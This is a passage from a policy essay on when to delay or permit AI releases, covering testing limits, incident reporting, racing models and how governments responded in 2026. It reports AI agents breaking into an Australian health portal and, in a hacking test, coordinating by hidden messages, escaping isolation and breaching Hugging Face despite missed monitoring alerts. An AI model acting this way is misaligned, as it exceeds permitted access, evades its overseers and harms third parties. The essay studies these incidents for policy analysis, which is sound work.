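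*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper commentary, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a related point about companies buying AI systems. A company that runs a limited pilot learns how well AI works in its own business, which it would not learn by waiting, and can decide later on full deployment. That is a good reason for a company to run pilots, but it learns mostly about its own profits, and harm to other people may not show up in its results.

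Neither assumption is right for every kind of harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a regulator can require limited testing before deciding on a full release.

### What laboratories can and cannot find

Laboratory tests work best when the harm comes directly from what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute found through testing, rather than from criminal use, that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network. No one would want to learn from actual use whether a model can help design a biological weapon. Holding a model back for a few weeks may reveal a lot about such abilities, provided testers have access to it.

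Tests are less reliable for rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials, which is feasible. For a failure that happens once in ten million uses, they need about 30 million. A popular chatbot could be used that many times in a day, so its users may find the failure long before a laboratory does.

Laboratory tests are worst at predicting how people and institutions will adapt. In Gans's homework example, a test can show that a chatbot writes a good essay, but not whether students will lose interest in learning or use the chatbot as a tutor. A change to a social media feed may also look harmless at first and alter people's behaviour only after millions have used it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his study, adds the examples of misinformation and the replacement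 of workers. A government would learn little about any of these by postponing AI for a year.

This supports part of Cochrane's case for reacting later. Economists have tried to predict how AI will affect jobs, but a government will learn more from watching what employers do. However, a harm discovered through use may be impossible to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of an irreversible harm is also about schools, so harms in education may be both discovered through use and irreversible.

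Older technologies show that learning by doing can also be slow and expensive. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) mentions leaded petrol and freon, a coolant for refrigerators. Governments eventually restricted both after finding that lead harmed people's health and chemicals like freon damaged the ozone layer. Companies were able to switch to alternatives, although these cost more at the time. Switching away from petrol cars has taken much longer, even though people have known for decades that they pollute more than electric ones.

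Some harms are not preceded by smaller ones that could serve as a warning. A model may be unable to cause a catastrophe until it reaches a certain level of ability, in which case years without one while models are weaker are very weak evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman's belief equation does not cover this case, because it assumes that a coming disaster could happen at any time. If a disaster could not have happened in the first ten years, a 20% belief that one is coming should still be 20% afterward. Even if a disaster were possible throughout, at a yearly rate of only 1%, ten years without one would lower that belief only from 20% to about 18%.

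Learning by doing doesn't help with catastrophic risks either, because the first clear sign of harm could be the catastrophe itself. Gans's argument for faster adoption mainly concerns harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the summary in *Economic Policy* limits his dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman to risks that are not existential. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats extreme tail risks, including AI catastrophes, as a case where a poorly designed rule can do especially badly. To learn about such risks, governments have to rely on tests of related abilities and on less serious accidents, if any occur.

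### The agent in the Australian health portal

Accidents are informative only if somebody notices them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

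OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's June intrusion into a Medicare portal by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's past training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company was reviewing them because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, the intrusion might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

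The company told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email the next afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

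The information took about three months to reach the top of the government. For the first 54 days OpenAI had not recorded the incident, for the next 29 it had not told the Australians, and for the last nine the news was moving through the government. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised the company's delay but said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

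Allowing a closed model could be justified if a serious harm would be discovered within about six months, and three months is still within that limit. But this was one incident, discovered through a review that another incident had prompted, so it would be rash to assume the next discovery will be as quick.

The case also complicates the distinction between laboratory learning and use. Gans's laboratory can discover harm without causing any. The Australian agent was still internal to OpenAI, but it could reach the internet and caused a real security breach. Delaying the model's public release would not have prevented this. Testing AI agents can be dangerous if the tests are not isolated from other people's computers.

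### What reporting and testing duties would add

A duty to report incidents could have shortened the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia did not. Counting from 12 August, a report would have arrived by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, 26 days earlier, or by 27 August under California's 15-day limit, two weeks earlier. But neither state's law requires a company to warn a foreign government, and a reporting duty helps in such cases only if it also covers breaches in which nobody gets hurt. Naming an office to receive reports also helps, so that they don't end up in an inbox that staff check once a day.

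A reporting deadline does not help with the first 54 days, because a company cannot report a problem before noticing it. To address that delay, a law would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do on other people's systems and to check those records promptly. This could be expensive with billions of runs, but developers could use software to flag the runs in which an agent reached an outside system it had no permission to enter, and have people review only those.

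Testing duties produce information even earlier. A test before internal use might have shown that the agent would break into a website when it could not find an answer any other way. Outside testers could also compare results from several companies, which no single company can do. A harmful tendency found in two developers' models is better evidence of a general problem than an incident at one of them.

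These duties change q, which the technology determines in both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's. The release example gives a rough idea of their value. Suppose a government allows a closed model and that s, the chance that a harmful release stays in place after its harm is known, is 0.3. Allowing the release is worth 4 + 6q(1 − s), so each increase of ten percentage points in q adds 0.42. The illustrative reporting duty in the discussion of repeal cost 0.1 per period, or 0.2 over two periods. Its benefit would exceed that cost if it raised q by five percentage points.

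The same increase of ten percentage points is worth even more to a government that imposes a hold, adding 0.6 if the government can always lift it. The duty can therefore be worthwhile under either policy.

For an open-weight model, only a testing duty can affect the decision whether to release it, since reports arrive after the release. The reports may still prevent harm by warning defenders or by showing the government what to test for in the next model.

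## How competition changes the value of waiting

In the release example, nobody else can act while the government waits. Real developers have rivals. If a rival takes the market during the wait, the information arrives too late to be of use, and the option to wait was worth little. Economists use the term pre-emption for moving early to get ahead of a rival. (This has nothing to do with the pre-emption of state laws.)

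### Why both companies move early

Suppose two companies, A and B, have built similar models for a market worth 100. There is a 20% chance that both models have the same dangerous flaw. If either company releases a flawed model, the disaster destroys the market and costs each company 40. If both wait for one period, they will find and repair any flaw, then split the market equally. A company that releases first gets 90% of the market, and the other gets 10%. The table shows the average payoffs, with A's first.

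| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 0, 64 |
| A releases now | 64, 0 | 32, 32 |

Releasing is better for A whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 64 by releasing and 50 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 32 by releasing and nothing by waiting. B is in the same position, so both release and get 32 each, although each would have got 50 if both had waited.

A company without rivals would wait, because waiting would be worth 100 to it and releasing now only 72. The option to wait is therefore worth 28 to it, but a company whose rival is about to release would lose 32 by waiting.

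A rule that made both companies wait would raise each one's payoff from 32 to 50, so both have a reason to support it. If the rule bound only A, A would get nothing and B would get 64, which is the same combined payoff as without the rule, and the chance of a disaster would still be 20%. An opinion article in Financial Express applies this reasoning to OpenAI, which could lose its lead if it spent six more months on safety tests while Anthropic or Google carried on. If the same rule applied to all three, testing would no longer put one company at a disadvantage.

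### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as able to perform all human cognitive tasks. The formulas here come from his May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, with some letters changed.

Deploying AGI costs a country I. With probability p the system is safe and brings a prize worth V, of which the second country gets a share w. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. The country that deploys first can expect

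(1 − w)pV − (1 − p)D − I

and the other can expect

wpV − (1 − p)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than

I / [(1 − 2w)p]

Tan assumes that w is close to zero, because AGI would give its owner decisive military and economic dominance. The table uses his formulas with w = 0 and the invented values I = 10 and p = 0.8.

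| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Going first beats going second if V exceeds | The first country expects a gain if V exceeds | Both countries together expect a gain if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

In the first row, a country will deploy for a prize of 20 even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from coming second. Tan calls the range of prizes from 12.5 to 22.5 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this range wider without deterring anyone. Nuclear deterrence works differently, since a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its opponent also refrains. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

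Tan concludes that smaller disasters, often called warning shots, will not slow the race. A warning shot may convince governments that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect who wants to go first. It can even speed up the race if a country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a country believes its own system is safe with probability 0.85 and the rival's with probability 0.75. If D is 40, the country will deploy for any prize above about 7. If D is 100, it will deploy even for a prize worth nothing, to prevent the rival from going first.

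But a warning shot could also lower governments' estimates of p. If p fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lowest prize worth racing for would double from 12.5 to 25. That might stop a race for a modest prize, but it is unlikely to stop a race for world domination. Tan accepts that a warning shot could help if it persuaded governments to change the payoffs.

One way to do so is to make the first country pay a penalty if its system proves unsafe. The second country doesn't pay it, so the penalty does not cancel out. In a winner-takes-all race, a penalty of D is enough to close the suicide region, because the first country will then deploy only if it expects to gain. Tan recommends 2D, which also takes account of the harm to the other country. (The formula in his first version gave a penalty of zero for such a race.)

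Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, or collect the money after one. He suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. But in his formula, developers pay the penalty only when the deployment goes wrong. If they lost the deposit every time they deployed without a certificate, a deposit of 16 would be enough in the first row, instead of 80. No authority today could take such a deposit from both the United States and China.

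### When the race is less desperate

The cost of the catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares going first with going second, assuming that if one country holds back, the other will deploy anyway. In the company example, A likewise gains 32 by releasing if B does, however bad the disaster would be. But if A can count on B to wait, A will wait too when the disaster would cost each company more than 110.

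Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, similarly found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they describe the situation before a race, whereas he describes a race already under way. The two results therefore differ mainly in what each side expects of the other. This makes verification valuable, and Tan agrees that a country could concentrate on safety if it knew its rival was far from deploying. But he warns that a country that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

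The winner-takes-all assumption matters just as much. In the first row of the table, guaranteeing the second country about 31% of the prize would have the same effect as the penalty of 80. So far, being second in AI has been worth a good deal more than nothing. Open models match closed ones within months, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors were still releasing models. AGI might be different, but nobody has evidence from an actual case. What leaders believe may be enough to start a race, and Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

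Tan leaves the value of the option to wait to future research, so he does not show that competition reduces it to zero. He cites a study by Weeds in which both rivals delay if the technology is uncertain enough, like marathon runners who pace each other before the sprint.

### Standards and delays in a race between companies

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) studies two companies that improve their AI systems over time and must decide when to release them. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and Qi calls it "preliminary and incomplete". In Qi's model, later releases are better and do less harm, but the first company to release gets more than half of the market.

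In his numerical example, the first company gets 70% of the market and the discount rate is 10%. If one unit of time is a year, a model reaches 63% of its maximum quality after one year and 86% after two. The table gives his results, with quality calculated from his formula. Welfare is the models' value to users minus the harm they do.

| Policy | Release after (years) | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
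| No rule | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Required delay of 0.19 years | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

A minimum standard works best because a company gains nothing by hurrying if it isn't allowed to release a model that falls below the standard. A tax makes companies pay for the harm they cause but leaves them a reason to be first. Voluntary commitments help only if each company believes the other will keep its promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other laboratories continued, according to Qi.

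The figure for the race without rules is probably too pessimistic. Under Qi's payoffs, the companies would not both release at 0.38 years. If one did, the other would get 0.21 by waiting until year 2.40 but only 0.15 by also releasing at 0.38 years. If one released early and the other late, welfare would be about 0.06, and the race would do roughly half as much damage as the table suggests.

Qi also claims that a required delay makes models worse. He assumes that a company must stop improving its model once it submits the model for review, and argues that both companies will therefore submit earlier. But this does not follow from his payoffs either. A delay that applies to both companies reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same proportion, so neither has a new reason to submit earlier. They would submit the same models as before and release them later.

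The danger is more realistic when the delay applies to only one company. Suppose a foreign rival faces no review and will release after 0.38 years. To release at the same time, a company whose review takes 0.19 years would have to submit its model after 0.19 years, at 17% of maximum quality instead of the 32% it would reach without a review. Letting companies improve their models during the review would avoid this, though the regulator would have to test the changes.

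Qi's case for standards has weaknesses too. He assumes that better models are safer, which is wrong for skills such as hacking. A regulator also has to define quality precisely, and Qi notes that the EU has had trouble writing its technical standards. He adds that companies may release earlier in places where a standard does not apply.

### When only one country holds back

A national law can solve the problem of competition between OpenAI and Anthropic because it binds both companies, but it can't solve that problem between the United States and China. An opinion article in Mint reports the objection that a pause could not last because both countries are so afraid of falling behind.

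Suppose that in the release example a foreign rival has an equivalent model, and that a harmless model benefits only the country that releases it while a harmful one damages everyone. As before, whether the model is harmful is known by the second period, and nobody can recall a release. If the rival releases its model at the start of a hold, the country suffers an expected loss of 12 over two periods and gains 8 by releasing its own model later if it is harmless. The hold is then worth −4, compared with 8 without the foreign release. Allowing the domestic release is worth 4 in both cases, so a hold is better only if the chance of a foreign release is below one third.

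If the public could use the foreign model just as well, the hold would be worth 4 even if the rival released its model, and would never be the worse choice. The case against holding alone is therefore strongest for military and other uses that benefit only the country that has the model. If both countries kept to a joint hold, it would be worth 8 either way.

Supporters of acting alone point out that a leading country can use some of its lead for safety. If its rival is six months behind, a two-month hold still leaves it ahead, and it can keep developing during the hold. Repeated pauses in development, however, would use up the lead. Estimates of the American lead are partly a matter of judgment. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it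 can catch up. The lag of 4 to 10 months for open models is a rough guide to the American lead, since the open models in the hacking tests were Chinese, but China may have better unpublished models.

Another reply is that a pause slows followers who copy from the leader's models, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of trying to do. Suppose half of a follower's progress comes from copying and this half stops when the leader pauses. A four-month pause in development would then shrink the leader's lead by about two months. The lead would shrink more if the follower could still learn from answers the leader's models had already given.

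Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their models are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a good argument against a long pause in development, but a much weaker one against testing before release, because defenders can use a model before the public does.

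### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China announced that the next round would take place in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in September he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

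Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump rejected any "globalist regulation", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump also said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

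None of these agreements requires either country to hold back a model, so they do little to end the race. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The incident channel could still help both governments learn about harms sooner. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted by VOA, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. So a domestic reporting duty would be useful even before the other country adopted one, and would make a later agreement easier.

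Competition gives developers less reason to wait voluntarily, which strengthens the case for rules that bind all of them. It also makes the value of a national rule depend on what the rule requires. Duties to report and test keep most of their value even if other countries do not adopt them, and a rule on sales can cover foreign companies as well as domestic ones. A country can also impose a short pause without giving up its lead. But a long pause by one country would prevent little harm unless its rivals slowed down too, by agreement or because they had less of its work to copy.

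## Whether governments act once the information arrives

Test results and incident reports have option value only if they could change what somebody does. Advocates of waiting often discuss how much a government will learn but not whether it would act on what it learns.

In the release example, c is the chance that a government does not act even when it has the evidence and a working legal instrument. If a government would never restrict a model, c is 1, so s, the chance that a harmful release stays in place, is also 1. Allowing the release is then worth 4 however likely the truth is to come out, so for this government learning first is the same as allowing the release permanently.

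A hold would not help much either, since it is worth only 2, rather than 8, if the government would release the model afterwards anyway.

### The July attack

The events of 2026 are a partial test of how institutions respond to evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents stuck on a test problem found a way to leave messages for one another and to get online. They then looked for answers on other companies' systems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They obtained limited private data, and none of this improved their test scores.

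One of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July. The developer, which had more expertise than any government, was therefore the first to have the information and not act on it.

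METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the message board, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). However, OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), which left out the missed warnings of May and June.

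In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In September, Australia learned of the intrusion into its health portal.

### What followed, and what was already under way

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The table lists the main responses up to early December and whether they were already under way.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Already under way before the disclosure? |
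|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | No |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Yes, as a draft from June |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | No |
| August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | No |
| August | European Commission sends its first information requests | Yes, the law had fixed the date of its powers |
| September | California adopts two laws on independent verification, then speeds them up | Probably the bills, but not the order to speed them up |
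| 29 September | Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord | No |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an industry-wide inquiry | Yes |
| October | Commission investigates the agents' attacks | No, but it used existing powers |
| November | House members form an AI safety caucus | No |
| 1 December | California's governor orders preparations for future AI laws | No |

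Some of these dates are misleading because the work began before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after the disclosure, but *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the broader Great American AI Act, which its sponsors had already drafted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as one of several measures that appeared within a few weeks, along with a new Illinois bill and a White House order on AI security. The FTC inquiry had also begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026).

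The Kill Switch Act is more clearly a response to the attack, but it might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

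In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that a few senators were still trying to act but had almost lost their chance to do so before the November elections. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but had shared the details with only a handful of companies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

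The elections changed who will control Congress from January. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though this is only a request. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require more incident reporting, as well as audits when AI systems help build their successors. In early December, however, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* still found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

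### Two readings of the response

An optimist can say that institutions responded within months, even though the United States had no federal law on frontier AI. Developers stopped valuable work, and OpenAI says its measures caused significant cost and delay. State prosecutors and the European Commission opened investigations. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

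But the responses with legal force mostly relied on powers that already existed. The Commission could investigate because the EU had passed the AI Act two years earlier. The fastest government action of the year came before the attack, when the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call this a standoff with effects on AI politics around the world. The standoff ended within three weeks. An administration that opposes binding safety rules can therefore quickly restrict a model and quickly change its mind when it has the power and wants to use it. This is better evidence for giving governments powers in advance than for relying on them to improvise.

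A pessimist can say that even an attack by AI agents on another company did not produce a binding federal law. The president can veto such a law, and the new Democratic majorities are too small to override him. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 senators and about 259 representatives, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes. He also thinks incident reporting and kill switches might win supermajorities, and suggests attaching measures to bills that Congress has to pass.

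Congress has other ways to act on evidence. It can investigate and decide which agencies get money, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). Funding matters because a government that is willing to act may still be unable to. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects lawmakers to ask how staff and budget cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency.

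Four and a half months is also a short time for a legislature. Suppose one thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress is responsive, meaning that it would pass a binding law after such an attack, taking two years on average, and a 50% chance that it would never pass one. If a responsive Congress is equally likely to act in any given month until it passes the law, there is an 83% chance that it would have passed nothing by early December. The lack of a law by then should therefore lower one's belief that Congress is responsive only from 50% to 45%. If there is still no law in July 2028, that belief should fall to 27%.

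The attack was also an imperfect test of c. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, and it shut the model away itself, so a government had no release to reverse. The damage was limited, and nobody knows whether Congress would have acted faster if people had died. We cannot tell how much of the later activity the attack caused, since voters were also worried about jobs and electricity bills, and a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia dominated November.

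In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. If it is the last, a government that needs several incidents before it acts has a high c in practice, even if it would act eventually. Tan's model predicts that warning shots will not slow a race at all. The pauses of 2026 count against the strongest version of that prediction, although most lasted only weeks.

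### Promises to act on evidence

A developer can also promise in advance how it will respond to bad news. In an "if-then" commitment, it agrees to have certain safeguards in place, or stop, if its models reach a certain dangerous capability. People can support such a commitment without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. A sceptic who thinks the capability is decades away should expect the promise to place no burden on the developer for decades.

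Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. An escape clause at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

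On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It kept its existing safeguards and now promises a public risk report every three to six months. It will still delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet match.

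Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has an incentive not to declare that it has reached it. The old pledge may therefore have made both the evidence and the response less reliable.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, but says Anthropic had always been able to revise it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him to hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider developers' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund, also rather negative at first, came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would probably not have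 kept, but they argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

The example of two companies sharing a market shows why such a promise is weak. If A keeps a promise to wait, it gives up 14 if B also waits and 32 if B releases its model. A will keep an unconditional promise only if it would lose more than 32 in trust by breaking it. If A promises to wait only as long as B waits, that threshold falls to 14, which may be why Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

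The temptation to break the promise also grows with the value of the market. If the market were worth 1,000 instead of 100 and a disaster still cost each company 40, the two penalties would have to exceed 212 and 320. A company's reputation would have to become much more valuable for the fear of losing it to be a sufficient penalty. Rivals can foresee this when the company makes the promise, so they have little reason to rely on it. A law can set the penalty high enough and apply it to both companies. A contract could do the same if the other party, perhaps a large customer, would lose enough from a breach to be willing to sue.

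Promises are more believable when they are easy to keep. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI may well keep to this, because stopping a test for a few hours is a small sacrifice. The policy is much weaker evidence that the company would give up a year's sales.

### What this means for c

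The value of c depends on who would have to act and what they would have to do. The June order suggests that c can be low when the government can restrict a closed model under an existing power, at least if it sees a threat to national security. If a restriction needs a new federal law, c is probably well above one half until January 2029, unless the president changes his mind or the next incident is much worse. Developers seem willing to pause for weeks after an embarrassing incident, but no developer is known to have paused alone for long enough to lose its place in the market.

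Even a fairly small c can change the decision. Suppose the truth is certain to come out, the government can always lift a hold, and the other two obstacles to withdrawing a harmful model each have a probability of 15%. Allowing the release is then better only if c is below about 8%.

However, this limit assumes that the government may fail to act on bad news but always acts on good news. If it were just as likely to leave an unnecessary hold in place, allowing the release would be better at any value of c. A hold therefore makes most sense when a government is slow to restrict models but quick to lift a hold. The present American administration may be like this, but it is also unlikely to impose a hold for safety reasons. So in the United States, c may depend more on the states for now, for example on whether California's next governor gets the shutdown authority he wants.

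## Rules designed to keep both choices open

The release example treats as fixed the chances that a harmful release stays in place (s), that a hold gets stuck (r) and that the truth is known in time (q). But a legislature can partly control these chances through how it writes a law. Several recent proposals are meant to make both kinds of mistake easier to correct, or to produce the evidence sooner.

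### Preparing to regulate without restricting anyone

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up the ability to regulate well later. The web version of *Radical Optionality* lists five assumptions:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may well arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
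- Nobody knows how and when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- It will have military as well as civilian uses, so it will eventually need some governance.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for this.

The full essay leaves out the second assumption, which barely weakens its argument, since a pessimist about AI has at least as much reason to want a capable government. The last assumption matters most, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing within a month could wait to do so until it needed them.

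Most of the measures are about information. Developers would report sensitive details, such as test results, to a government office and publish the rest. According to *Radical Optionality*, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Companies would not be allowed to fire employees who warned the government of a serious danger, even if nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53 already protects some of these employees, but only those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks.

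Governments would also hire more experts than they need now, perhaps with a reserve of outside specialists to call on in an emergency. They would write security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, since better security lowers s directly, and could make meeting those standards a condition of federal contracts.

Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear the cost. They would let governments spend almost without limit, because so much is at stake that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. The claim about the burden is credible for reports and whistleblower protection, but less so for audits, which they admit would burden companies a little more, or for security good enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. The argument for spending doesn't help a government choose between measures, because it would justify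 almost any of them.

Some critics fear that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise this will never happen. Even a small effect of this kind matters. In the release example, if the truth is certain to come out and each of the three obstacles to withdrawing a harmful model has a probability of 15%, allowing the release is worth about 7.7. If better preparation reduces the chance of government inaction from 15% to 5%, the value rises to about 8.1. But the gain disappears if the new powers also create a chance of slightly more than 5% that the government bans the model from the start for no good reason.

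Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures only produce information or expertise, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They chose to leave out wider emergency powers. In their view, the US Department of War had apparently abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Leaving these powers out makes the programme safer, but an agency that knows a model is dangerous still needs a legal power to have it withdrawn.

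People who want stricter rules object that preparation doesn't restrain anyone. Bullock accepts that the programme doesn't go far enough for them but thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo. Their objection is strongest for open-weight models, because even the best-informed agency cannot recall them once they are released.

*Radical Optionality* accepts that real restrictions may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent, but does not say what evidence should trigger them. A reader of Bullock's article called this the harder problem. Another reader doubted that the United States could build the expert staff, pointing out that the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

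### Thresholds that an agency can update

Winter and Bullock also recommend that legislatures let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition regularly. Their main example is California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released R1. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have had to pass another bill to cover such models.

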